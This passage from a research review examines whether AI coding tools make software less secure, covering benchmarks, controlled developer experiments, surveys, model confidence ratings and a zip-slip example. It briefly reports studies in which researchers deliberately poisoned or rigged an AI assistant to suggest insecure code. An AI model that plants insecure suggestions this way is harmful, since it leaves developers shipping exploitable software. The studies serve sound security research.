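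*SWE-chat* found the opposite. When an agent wrote almost all of a commit, Semgrep found 0.47 problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone and 0.15 for commits they wrote together with an agent. Developers choose which work to give an agent, so neither study can separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of the task. Kraishan also looked only at projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and people may be more careful about what they submit to popular projects.

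*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matches code that is probably AI-generated with similar human code, and finds that other comparisons depend on the programming language.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. Whether this means AI code was safer depends on how much of the code people wrote. If they wrote 75% of it, human and AI code had vulnerabilities at about the same rate. If they wrote 95%, a given amount of AI code was several times as likely to contain a vulnerability as the same amount of human code.

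Some researchers count how often projects later reverse a change. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), projects reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. In Kraishan's data, they reversed 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% of those from people. These lower rates are good evidence that the code worked but little evidence that it was secure, since vulnerabilities often go unnoticed.

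Scanning one commit at a time also misses flaws introduced over several commits. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) contains 15 known vulnerabilities in Python projects, each introduced over more than one commit. Scanners that looked at each commit separately caught two, and scanning the whole codebase caught four. Scanner counts could therefore be too low for both human-written and agent-written code.

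### The missing human baseline

A failure rate without a human baseline does not show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Pearce and colleagues did not have programmers complete the same 89 programs, and Veracode's figures include no human score. Programmers might have made many of the same mistakes, since these are among the most common in human-written software.

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tried to compare Copilot with human developers. They found 153 places in C and C++ projects where developers had introduced a vulnerability, removed the faulty code and everything after it, and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the developers' eventual repair in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63, it wrote something else, which might have been safe or had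 a different flaw.

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot only on cases in which human developers had failed, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. This weakens their conclusion that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. If they had collected Copilot's failures and given those tasks to people, the people would probably have looked better. Copilot may also have seen some of the repairs during training, although the researchers found no firm evidence of this.

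The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* has the same bias in favour of AI. The original developers left a vulnerability in all 150 cases, so they would have scored zero, compared with 25.1% for Claude Fable 5. Neither Claude Fable 5's higher score nor its failure on 75% of the tasks shows whether agents are safer than people.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human and generated code without selecting cases by who had failed. The study took 787,562 functions that people had written for public projects and had three families of older models write each one from its description. In Python, Semgrep flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the generated ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the generated ones. In C, the shares were similar, but the human code had 13,565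 of the most serious findings, while the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491, depending on the model.

The generated functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which left fewer places for mistakes, and nobody checked whether they worked. However, the human functions came from established projects, where other people may have reviewed and fixed them, while the models' functions were first drafts.

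Improta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which at least two of the older models had done badly. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its functions and 22.7% of the human ones. For serious findings, the gap was clear only in Python (7.5% against 1.5%), and there was almost no difference in Java or C. The choice of tasks biases the comparison against the AI, but the results are still some evidence that a recent model's first draft is less secure than published human code in Python and about as secure in Java and C.

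A fairer test would give people and agents the same specifications, then attack both sets of programs. Wu and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test, but half of the largest ones involve replacing about 2,500 lines or more, which could take a programmer weeks.

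## What experiments show about developers who use AI help

A vulnerability in a model's first draft does no harm if the developer removes it before the code ships. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) points out that people easily confuse the claim that AI tools generate insecure code with the claim that developers who use those tools ship more insecure code. Benchmarks test the first claim. To test the second, researchers give some developers an AI tool, have others work without one, and compare the finished programs.

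At least five experiments have studied developers who use AI help. The first three used versions of Codex and Copilot that their makers replaced long ago. All five tested tools that suggest code or answer questions, so they provide little evidence about developers who have an agent write whole changes.

### The first experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people access to a Codex model and had 14 others work without AI. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. All participants knew the tasks were related to security, could search the web, and had two hours. On four of the five tasks analysed, a smaller share of people wrote secure code with AI than without it.

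| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the encryption task, 17 of the 33 people with AI help wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. People with AI help were more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as ones that swap each letter for another. One participant got code that encrypted messages properly but discarded the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering, so the participant assumed the tag wasn't needed.

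In the file task, the model's code often checked only that the requested path began with /safedir, the permitted folder. A path such as /safedir/../passwords passes that check, even though the two dots lead back out of the folder. People who avoided this mistake already knew about it or learned about it while searching the web. Those with AI may have searched less.

These percentages represent very few people. In the signing task, 3% is one person and 21% is three. Perry and colleagues also estimated that access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks, after adjusting for participants' programming experience and security classes. But if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time (p = 0.056), just above the usual limit of 5%. No single task showed a significant effect in this analysis after the researchers corrected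 for testing several at once.

Perry and colleagues' result on database code is less certain than they report. They write that 36% of people with AI help produced code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, a difference they call statistically significant. But their breakdown of the answers implies 21% for the group without AI, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance.

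Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, tested a less powerful Codex model and found little harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and a randomly chosen half received suggestions from the model as they typed. The program stored the list as a chain of records linked by memory addresses, which gives a programmer many chances to misuse memory. Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing who had used AI, and recorded every flaw they found.

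An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups, but in a small study it can easily miss a real one. Sandoval and colleagues wanted to find out whether any harm from AI help was small, so they used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The test assumes that the AI group has over 10% more severe flaws per line than the other group, then checks whether the data contradict that. If people without AI made 10 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, for example, the test would check whether the data rule out a rate above 11 for people with AI. The data ruled out an increase of over 10% for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The 10% limit comes from medical trials, and the researchers acknowledge that software security has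 no agreed equivalent.

The result also depends on counting flaws per line. Students with AI wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines against 248, and had about 6% more severe flaws per function that compiled (2.21 against 2.09). They also got more functions to compile, and those functions contained 451 severe flaws in total, against 290 for students without AI. Counting per line or per function more fairly measures how carefully people worked, since the students without AI would have added more flaws by finishing their programs. But every flaw helps an attacker, regardless of the program's length.

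AI suggestions supplied 34% of the lines in the AI group's code and 36% of its flaws, so the model and the students made mistakes at about the same rate. But the model repeated some mistakes many times. In the AI group, 24 students stored the address of an item's name without copying the name, so the program could later read memory it had released. In 17 of those cases, the mistake first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 20 suggestions containing it, accepted 10, and left the mistake in five places.

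In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, each write one C program with Copilot and another without it. They told everyone to write secure code, checked each working program for 11 or 12 kinds of vulnerability, and scored it out of 100. For the easier program, which signed a user in, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot.

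The harder program carried out a list of transactions from a file and then renamed the file. On this program, the median was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, a difference of 1.5 of the 12 kinds of vulnerability. Asare and colleagues suggest that struggling participants cared more about finding any solution than a secure one, while Copilot's suggestions stayed as good as before. That is plausible, but a gap at least this large would arise about a third of the time if Copilot made no difference (p = 0.36), so the experiment is only weak evidence that AI helps more with harder problems.

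### Newer experiments with working developers

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment with 159 professional developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They divided the developers into three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Everyone wrote part of a web application in Python, with registration, login, and a list of links that users could add to or delete from. The researchers asked them to pay attention to security, then checked each of the 138 working programs for five kinds of vulnerability and gave it one point for each kind it didn't have.

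| Vulnerability | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepting requests that another website tricked the user's browser into sending | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 across all three groups, and p = 0.065 for paid Gemini against no AI). Most of the apparent improvement came from password storage and SQL injection. Developers already knew about SQL injection. Nineteen mentioned taking steps against it, while only four mentioned forged requests and two cross-site scripting. Gemini apparently did little to protect developers from dangers they hadn't already thought of.

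Programming experience did make a significant difference, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Each additional standard deviation of experience, or about five years, went with roughly 23% higher odds of passing a check. Some experienced participants said they had used their own knowledge to test and correct Gemini's output. But Bappy and colleagues watched professional engineers do security-relevant tasks with AI and found that experience didn't reliably predict how well the engineers did.

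Security experience had no significant effect in Jost and colleagues' data. Developers without it averaged 2.68 with paid Gemini and 1.80 without AI, while those with some averaged 2.00 and 1.81. Perhaps Gemini helps novices most, or people who consider themselves knowledgeable check less. The two novice groups had only 19 or 20 people each, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (July 2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues studied how professionals use existing security components. Each of 44 developers completed two Java tasks. One task required a program to make an encrypted connection to a server. The other required it to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, a system that lets a program read someone's Google data without learning their password. Each developer did one task with a version of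 Copilot running on GPT-4o and the other without AI.

Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, as did 10 of the 22 without it. The average time on that task was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

Nobody wrote a fully secure program for either task, with or without Copilot. Every connection program failed to check that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, belonged to the site the program meant to reach. An attacker could present a valid certificate for another site and read the traffic. A program with a single flaw did not count as fully secure, but Copilot also made little difference to how often individual flaws appeared. Of the 22 people in each group, 18 with Copilot and 19 without it used an outdated encryption protocol or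 left the choice of protocol open.

An AI tool can increase the risk from insecure code just by making more of it work, because a team may well ship an insecure login system, but only if it runs. In Mousavi and colleagues' OAuth task, people with Copilot produced twice as many working programs as people without it, all of them insecure.

The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only two of them deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and stopped without following it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer contained all three flaws that the researchers found in the connection task, including code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the certificate flaw when the developer asked it to check its work. Perry and colleagues' participants also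 rarely raised security, mentioning it in only 1% of their prompts.

Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocols, but only 42% of the missing checks on the certificate's owner. For the OAuth programs, it recommended safer storage of secrets but overlooked several other flaws entirely. Asking for security helped but left many flaws in place, as it did in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

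### Why the results conflict

The five experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to a single cause. Egli and Balebako (2026) note in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that researchers still have no standard method for such comparisons.

| Experiment | Participants | AI tool | People with AI / without | Were they told that security mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
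| Perry and colleagues | Mostly students | Codex, in a separate window | 33 / 14 | They knew the problems were security-related |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Students | An older Codex model, as they typed | 29 / 29 | No, the task was to write working functions |
| Asare and colleagues | Mostly students | Copilot | The same 25, on different problems | Yes |
| Jost and colleagues | Mostly working developers | Gemini, free or paid | 106 / 53 | Yes |
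| Mousavi and colleagues | Professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | The same 44, on different tasks | Yes |

All of these studies are too small to reliably detect some worthwhile improvements. If AI help reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 40% to 30%, for example, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The largest groups in these experiments had 53.

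Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium effect (0.25 on the scale they used). The differences they observed were about 0.18. If the true effect were small (0.1), a study with 159 people would detect it less than one time in five. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the groups were equal. The data are compatible with paid Gemini having no benefit, but also with it doubling the odds of passing a check.

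A study can also miss a difference because the task is too hard. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program, so counting fully secure programs can't show whether AI helped. Sandoval similarly argues that people make so many mistakes in C anyway that the effect of an AI tool may be hidden. He expects that a study of a web application, where injection and login flaws dominate, could give the opposite result to his own.

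The choice of task probably explains part of the disagreement between the early studies. C was the only language in which Perry and colleagues saw no clear harm, and Sandoval's and Asare's groups both used C. Perry and colleagues' Python tasks depended heavily on picking a sound cryptographic library, and Codex often picked ones whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. Recent models do well on Veracode's tests for weak cryptography, so developers using AI might well do better if the encryption task were repeated now.

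The quality of the suggestions also affects how secure the code is. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which professionals were more likely to write insecure code when the researchers had deliberately poisoned the AI tool. People don't reliably filter out bad suggestions, so results from an old model may not hold for a newer one, whose suggestions could be better or worse.

The instructions researchers give participants can make a bigger difference than any yet measured between people with and without AI. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues had 20 computer science students write the registration and login code for a social network, before AI coding tools existed. Ten were told to store passwords securely. The other ten all stored them as plain text, which anyone who stole the database could have read. Some of the students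 understood secure storage well but didn't apply it. Experiments that tell everyone to pay attention to security may therefore make participants, with or without AI, more careful than they would be at work, where they are usually just asked for a feature.

Researchers also differ in which programs they count. Egli and Balebako recommend checking security only in code that passes its functional tests, since a program that does nothing can look safe. But this can make the groups less comparable, even if researchers assigned people to them at random. On Mousavi and colleagues' OAuth task, fewer than half of the people without Copilot got a program working, while nearly everyone with Copilot did. The people who succeeded without Copilot were probably the more skilled ones in their group, so comparing only working programs would be unfair to Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues reduced this problem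 by including programs that needed only minor repairs.

Some people assigned to work without AI may have used it anyway. Jost and colleagues excluded seven who admitted this, but the developers worked remotely, so nobody could verify what the rest did. Any undisclosed use would have made the groups look more alike than they should. Mousavi and colleagues recorded participants' screens, so undetected use is less likely in their experiment.

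### Whether AI help causes over-confidence

Developers overrated the security of their code before they had AI tools. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, by Acar, Backes and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants wrongly believed their code was secure in about 20% of the tasks where the code worked. To show that AI causes overconfidence, researchers must therefore show that developers overrate their code more with AI than without it.

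Perry and colleagues have the best evidence that AI help makes developers overconfident about the security of their code. On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did, including on the four tasks where they did worse. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without, but the 2.0 apparently comes from just two people. Sandoval and colleagues reported no comparable ratings.

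In Asare and colleagues' experiment, people with Copilot were more confident about the harder program, but their programs also scored somewhat higher, so the extra confidence may have been justified. On the easier program, the researchers saw no clear relationship between confidence and security in either group.

Jost and colleagues had participants rate the security of their own solutions out of 7. The averages were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The actual security scores rose in the same order, so the small increase in confidence isn't evidence of greater over-confidence. Ratings were high in all three groups, even the one without AI, whose developers avoided fewer than two of the five kinds of vulnerability on average.

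Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they had solved each task securely. On the connection task, 77% of those without Copilot agreed, compared with 64% of those with it. On the OAuth task the figures were reversed, at 64% without Copilot and 77% with it. Far more participants got their OAuth program working with Copilot, and they may have taken that as a sign that it was secure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on the ratings. Across both tasks, participants recognised that their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 cases.

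These results show that developers often think insecure code is secure, whether or not they use AI. The evidence that AI makes this worse is much weaker, because it comes mainly from one small study of a now outdated model. Newer studies don't confirm the effect, but they are too small to rule out a modest one. Even if AI doesn't change developers' judgement, a developer who produces twice as much code with the same misplaced confidence will ship more vulnerabilities.

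Perry and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI less wrote safer code. On the file task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. On the signing task the averages were 1.0 and 3.5, although the 1.0 is a single person's rating. Distrust may not have made the code safer, because the researchers asked about trust afterwards, and people may have lost trust after noticing bad suggestions.

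Security knowledge could also explain the distrust and the safer code. On the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9% of the AI's outputs into their programs, while the others copied 22%. Across all the tasks, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the AI produced, so the people who wrote them evidently knew what to change. Warning developers to be more suspicious would not teach them this.

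## Whether developers are warier where security matters

Developers say they check AI-generated code more carefully when more depends on it. But when researchers have watched them work, few have looked for security flaws. The experiments comparing developers with and without AI don't show whether developers adjust their care to the stakes, because they didn't test whether the same people would have been less careful with code where security mattered less.

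### What engineers said and what they did

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, each with one to five years' experience, about security and AI tools. Immediately after the interviews, they watched 14 of the engineers work with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could add a feature to a web application, set up a new project, or fix a function that sometimes saved one user's files in another's folder. One person did all three. The researchers left security requirements out of the instructions to see who would think of them unprompted.

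In the interviews, most participants rated their trust in AI-generated code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and a majority said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work. In the coding sessions, only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

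One of the two was building an endpoint (an address where a server accepts requests) for updating a user's profile. The browser sends a user number, a display name and a short biography. Gemini's code updated whichever profile matched the user number in the request. Suppose Alice is user 123 and Bob is user 124. When Alice edits her own profile, her browser sends 123 and everything works. But Alice controls what her browser sends, and if she changes the number to 124, the server overwrites Bob's profile with whatever she typed.

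The server should identify the requester from the session, a record it creates when someone logs in, and refuse the request if the numbers differ. As with the invoice page, an ordinary test would pass whether or not the server makes this check. To expose the flaw, a test has to log in as Alice and try to edit Bob's profile.

The instructions made this mistake easy because they listed the user number among the fields the endpoint had to handle. An engineer who only compared the code with the instructions would have found nothing wrong. The engineer who caught the flaw had two years' experience and immediately noticed that nothing checked who was making the request. Only six people attempted this task, and the agent may not have made the same mistake for all of them, so the example can't show how often engineers miss this flaw.

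The other engineer fixed the file-upload bug and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. Its answer covered attacks that flood a server with requests, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. Developers can ask that question even if they know little about security, but a model's review can miss some flaws, as Mousavi and colleagues found with Copilot.

At least 12 of the 14 participants in Bappy and colleagues' study did not mention security in their first prompt, although they had been interviewed about it minutes earlier. The interview should have made them more alert to security than usual, so engineers may mention it even less in ordinary work. The exact count is unclear because Bappy and colleagues report in the abstract and most of the text that none of the 14 mentioned security, but in one passage that 12 left it out, which implies that two included it.

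They may also take more care when the code is for real use. One participant was satisfied with the agent's output but said he wouldn't be in his actual job. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who asked ChatGPT about password validation. The student adopted every suggestion in the reply except to use BCrypt, which scrambles passwords so that they are slow to guess. The student later said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been doing the task for a company, but nobody has observed whether they would.

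### The claim that trust was uniform

Bappy and colleagues also conclude that their participants trusted boilerplate and security-critical code about equally. If so, their trust had very poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because a large difference in risk barely changed it. But the evidence for this is weak. The interview guide includes a question about how much people trust AI-generated code but none comparing different kinds of code, so the ratings of 4 to 7 appear to describe AI-generated code in general. All but one participant did a single task, so the researchers could hardly compare how the same person treated boilerplate and sensitive code. The conclusion seems to rest mainly on the coding sessions, in which few participants checked the sensitive parts more carefully.

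Some of the interviews, however, suggest that developers are warier when more is at stake. Several participants said they review production code more rigorously than internal or experimental code. One chose to set up a new project because he would give that kind of work to AI "without any thought", but said he wouldn't trust it to debug. Bappy and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which Wang and colleagues found that developers' trust varied with the task's complexity and stakes.

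These accounts are consistent if engineers judge risk by the type of project or task rather than by what each piece of code protects. An engineer might be very careful with anything called "login" or "encryption" but treat a profile page as routine, even though its code also controls who can change whose data. This would explain why people who described access-control flaws in the interview didn't look for one in the coding session that followed. But it is only one possible explanation, and a study of 15 people recruited largely through personal contacts can't establish it.

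### What teams use AI for

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers many more developers, 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work. In October 2025, Sonar asked them which kinds of work at their team or company involved AI.

| Kind of work | Share whose team or company used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Prototypes and experiments | 88% |
| Internal, non-critical production software | 83% |
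| Customer-facing applications | 73% |
| Business-critical or mission-critical services | 58% |

The share using AI falls as the stakes rise, though it is still more than half for critical services. Teams could be warier of AI in important code, but the share could also fall because some teams have no critical services. If 66% of the respondents' teams had such services and 88% of those teams used AI on them, the survey would still show 58%, without any team being more cautious. A company might also ban AI from critical code that its developers would willingly let it write. The question was about use, so the answers don't measure how much anyone trusted the result.

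In Sonar's survey, 44% of respondents whose teams had at least tried agents used them for debugging, and 28% used them for fixing vulnerabilities. Those who had used agents rated them about equally effective at both, with 47% calling them very or extremely effective at debugging and 48% at fixing vulnerabilities. Teams may be more reluctant to give agents security work for reasons other than poor results, or they may have fewer vulnerabilities to fix than ordinary bugs.

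*AI Code in the Wild* provides evidence from code instead of surveys. In commits to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025, AI-generated code was concentrated in tests, documentation, refactoring and the routine code that connects components. People still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. This could be because developers were wary, but models were also much worse at complicated code for most of that period.

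Reviewers seem to treat agents' security work differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that agents' security-related pull requests had a median review time of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for their other pull requests. They also received more than twice as many comments and were less likely to be merged. However, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* cites earlier research showing that human-written security patches also get stricter review than ordinary bug fixes, so the extra time may have little to do with AI. The extra review also protects only changes that reviewers recognise as security-related, and they might not recognise a pull request called "add profile editing" as one.

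### What "always check" means

Sonar's survey became better known for its figure on checking AI-generated code. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check it, and Sonar said in the headline of its own press release that only 48% verify it. The survey asked whether people agreed that they always check such code before committing it, and 48% agreed completely, 27% agreed somewhat, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Someone who checks nine changes out of ten can't honestly agree completely, and even those who disagreed may check most of the time.

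Skipping some checks isn't necessarily wrong, either. A developer who reads every line of payment code but only runs a throwaway prototype doesn't always check, yet may be putting the effort where it belongs. Sonar would have had to ask how often people check each kind of code to find out whether they work this way.

The survey's other headline figure, that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, has a similar problem. It includes everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust it, so even people who trust it a great deal are counted. Sonar benefits from making the gap between trust and checking look large, because it sells SonarQube, a scanner for checking code. Its report ends with a chapter on the product, in which Sonar writes that non-users were 80% more likely than users to report that AI had made outages more frequent (7% compared with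 4%).

### Whether a model's confidence predicts security

Developers can learn from experience which suggestions to trust, but mostly from mistakes they notice. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 students before and after they used Copilot. Their trust rose on average, both after a first lesson and after a ten-day project. Incorrect suggestions were one of the main reasons students gave for trusting it less. An insecure suggestion that works usually doesn't give them a reason to trust it less, so their trust can grow even when the code is unsafe.

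If a model could identify which of its programs were likely to be insecure, a coding tool could warn the developer. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with three models, each of which wrote 12,000 Python programs for 100 security-critical tasks. After writing a program, the model estimated the probability that it was secure. The researchers then ran the program, tested whether it worked, and attacked it.

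They measured calibration error, which is how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. They sorted the programs into ten groups by confidence, found the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of programs that were secure, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of programs in the group) × |average confidence − share secure|.

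Suppose a model rates 60 of 100 programs 90% likely to be secure and the other 40 programs 50% likely. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second turn out to be secure, the predicted and actual rates differ by 0.40 and 0.25, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.34. Perfect calibration would give zero.

| Model | Error, all programs | Error, working programs only | Programs rated at least 80% likely to be secure that failed |
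|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 34% of all programs |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 18% of all programs |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 38% of all programs |

The errors for working programs are the fairer measure, because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code worked when judging its security, but then counted broken programs as insecure. Those errors are still large. Only about 14% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs both worked and withstood the attacks. Even if it had rated every one of those 80% or higher, at least 70% of the programs it rated that highly would have been broken or insecure.

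The models did worse in larger codebases. Siddiq and colleagues also had them repair 125 known vulnerabilities in real projects, and the calibration error was about 0.5 for all three, counting only the repairs that could be built. Two of the models are small or fairly old, so today's best models may judge their own code better.

A low calibration error wouldn't guarantee useful ratings. If GPT-4o-mini had rated every program 14% likely to be secure, its error would have been close to zero, but developers couldn't have used the ratings to find the secure programs. For that, secure programs need higher ratings than insecure ones, which is possible even if the model is overconfident. Siddiq and colleagues therefore suggest using a model's confidence to decide which code a person should review first, but not whether to ship it.

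By their figures, sending a reviewer every program that GPT-4o-mini rated below 80% would have caught about 60% of the bad ones. Whether that is useful depends on how many good programs the reviewer would also have to read. At most 2.4% of the model's own attempts to repair the doubtful programs succeeded.

Calibration also depended on how the researchers asked for a rating. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before giving its rating, its calibration error fell to about 0.07 at settings that made its output more random. At the least random setting, the same method raised Gemini's error to 0.70. A toolmaker would therefore have to test the ratings again for each model and setting.

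### Highlighting uncertain code

Shah and colleagues describe interviews in which Wang and colleagues identified the lack of a confidence level for each suggestion as a weakness in Copilot. A language model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so a coding tool could highlight passages as doubtful where the chosen piece had a low probability.

These probabilities measure how expected the code is, not how safe it is, so an insecure line that appears in thousands of public programs may have a high probability. When Siddiq and colleagues combined the probabilities into one score for each program, the calibration error was about 0.80 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. (They couldn't get the probabilities for Qwen.) Nearly every program scored above 0.8, whether or not it was secure. A tool that warned whenever the score fell below 0.8 would have flagged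 fewer than 4% of GPT-4o-mini's bad programs and fewer than 1% of Gemini's.

Highlighting individual lines might work better than scoring whole programs. But it would probably have missed the flaw in the profile endpoint, because taking the user number from the request was the obvious way to follow the instructions.

A tool could instead show several versions of the code. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's answers after seeing several answers that might disagree. With code, if one version took the user's identity from the session and another took it from the request, a developer might ask why they differ. Comparing versions wouldn't reveal a flaw they all shared, and each of the six models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark failed more than half of the tasks.

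### Warnings and security instructions

A more direct approach is to tell developers when a suggestion is unsafe. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, had 76 freelance developers write code to store passwords. The researchers gave most of them an AI assistant rigged to suggest MD5, an old function so fast that an attacker can try billions of guesses a second. Security prompts, warnings about the suggestion and published guidelines all made the developers more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those who learned that the suggestion was insecure accepted weak code. They wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

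About two thirds of the people who got a warning avoided the weak code, which would be a worthwhile result for such a simple measure. But the researchers had planted the flaw, so they knew the warning was right. A real tool would have to find flaws itself and would sometimes be wrong, and people tend to ignore automation that often gives false alarms.

Security advice in a model's reply can also work. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examines real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. In 69 of them, ChatGPT gave security advice the user hadn't asked for, and in 14 of those the user followed up on it. In one, ChatGPT mentioned prepared statements, which prevent SQL injection by keeping typed text separate from database commands, and the user asked it to rewrite the code that way. Most of the 69 included only general advice, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind,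 without identifying what needed attention.

Yardim and colleagues tested an even simpler measure, telling developers at the start to store passwords securely. Among 80 freelancers, this instruction significantly improved the results, and it still worked when they also had to use AI. In a smaller study with students, four of the five told both to use AI and to store passwords securely produced working code that scrambled the passwords, compared with two of the five told only to use AI.

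Even with the instruction, the students didn't always put security first. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt to one of those four, who had trouble adding it to the project and asked for a method that needed no extra library. The replacement was less safe because it used a fast function and left out the salt, random data that makes identical passwords look different once scrambled. The student knew the code was sensitive but submitted it anyway.

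An instruction like this also works only if somebody recognises beforehand that the task is sensitive. That is easy with password storage but harder with a form for editing a profile. Bappy and colleagues propose that tools make engineers confirm the security requirements before generating sensitive code. For the profile form, a tool could prompt the engineer to specify who may edit each profile, which the engineer probably knows and the model can only guess. The tool would still need a way to identify which tasks need such a prompt, because engineers might soon click through without reading if it appeared for every change.

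## What tests and scanners can show, from web applications to cryptographic libraries

A team can run the same tests and scanners on every change, even if no one has noticed that the change is sensitive. But these checks are much more likely to catch some kinds of flaws than others. A few lines of test code may be enough to detect a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a server's files, while a missing permission rule can go undetected by every tool the team has.

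### An archive that writes outside its folder

Suppose a web application lets customers upload a zip archive of documents and unpacks it into the folder /data/imports. The program appends each file's name to the folder's path and writes the contents there, so report.pdf ends up at /data/imports/report.pdf. A functional test uploads an archive of ordinary documents, checks that they all arrive intact, and passes.

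But an attacker who makes the archive can name a file ../../app/login.py. Each pair of dots means "go up one folder", so the program writes the file to /app/login.py and replaces the application's login code with the attacker's. Developers call this flaw zip slip. Wu and colleagues use a similar importer to illustrate what functional checks miss.

An attack test imitates an attacker by building an archive that contains a file named ../outside.txt, uploading it, and looking for outside.txt in /data. If the file is there, the code is vulnerable. A developer can fix the importer by making it work out each file's full path before writing the file and refuse any path outside the folder.

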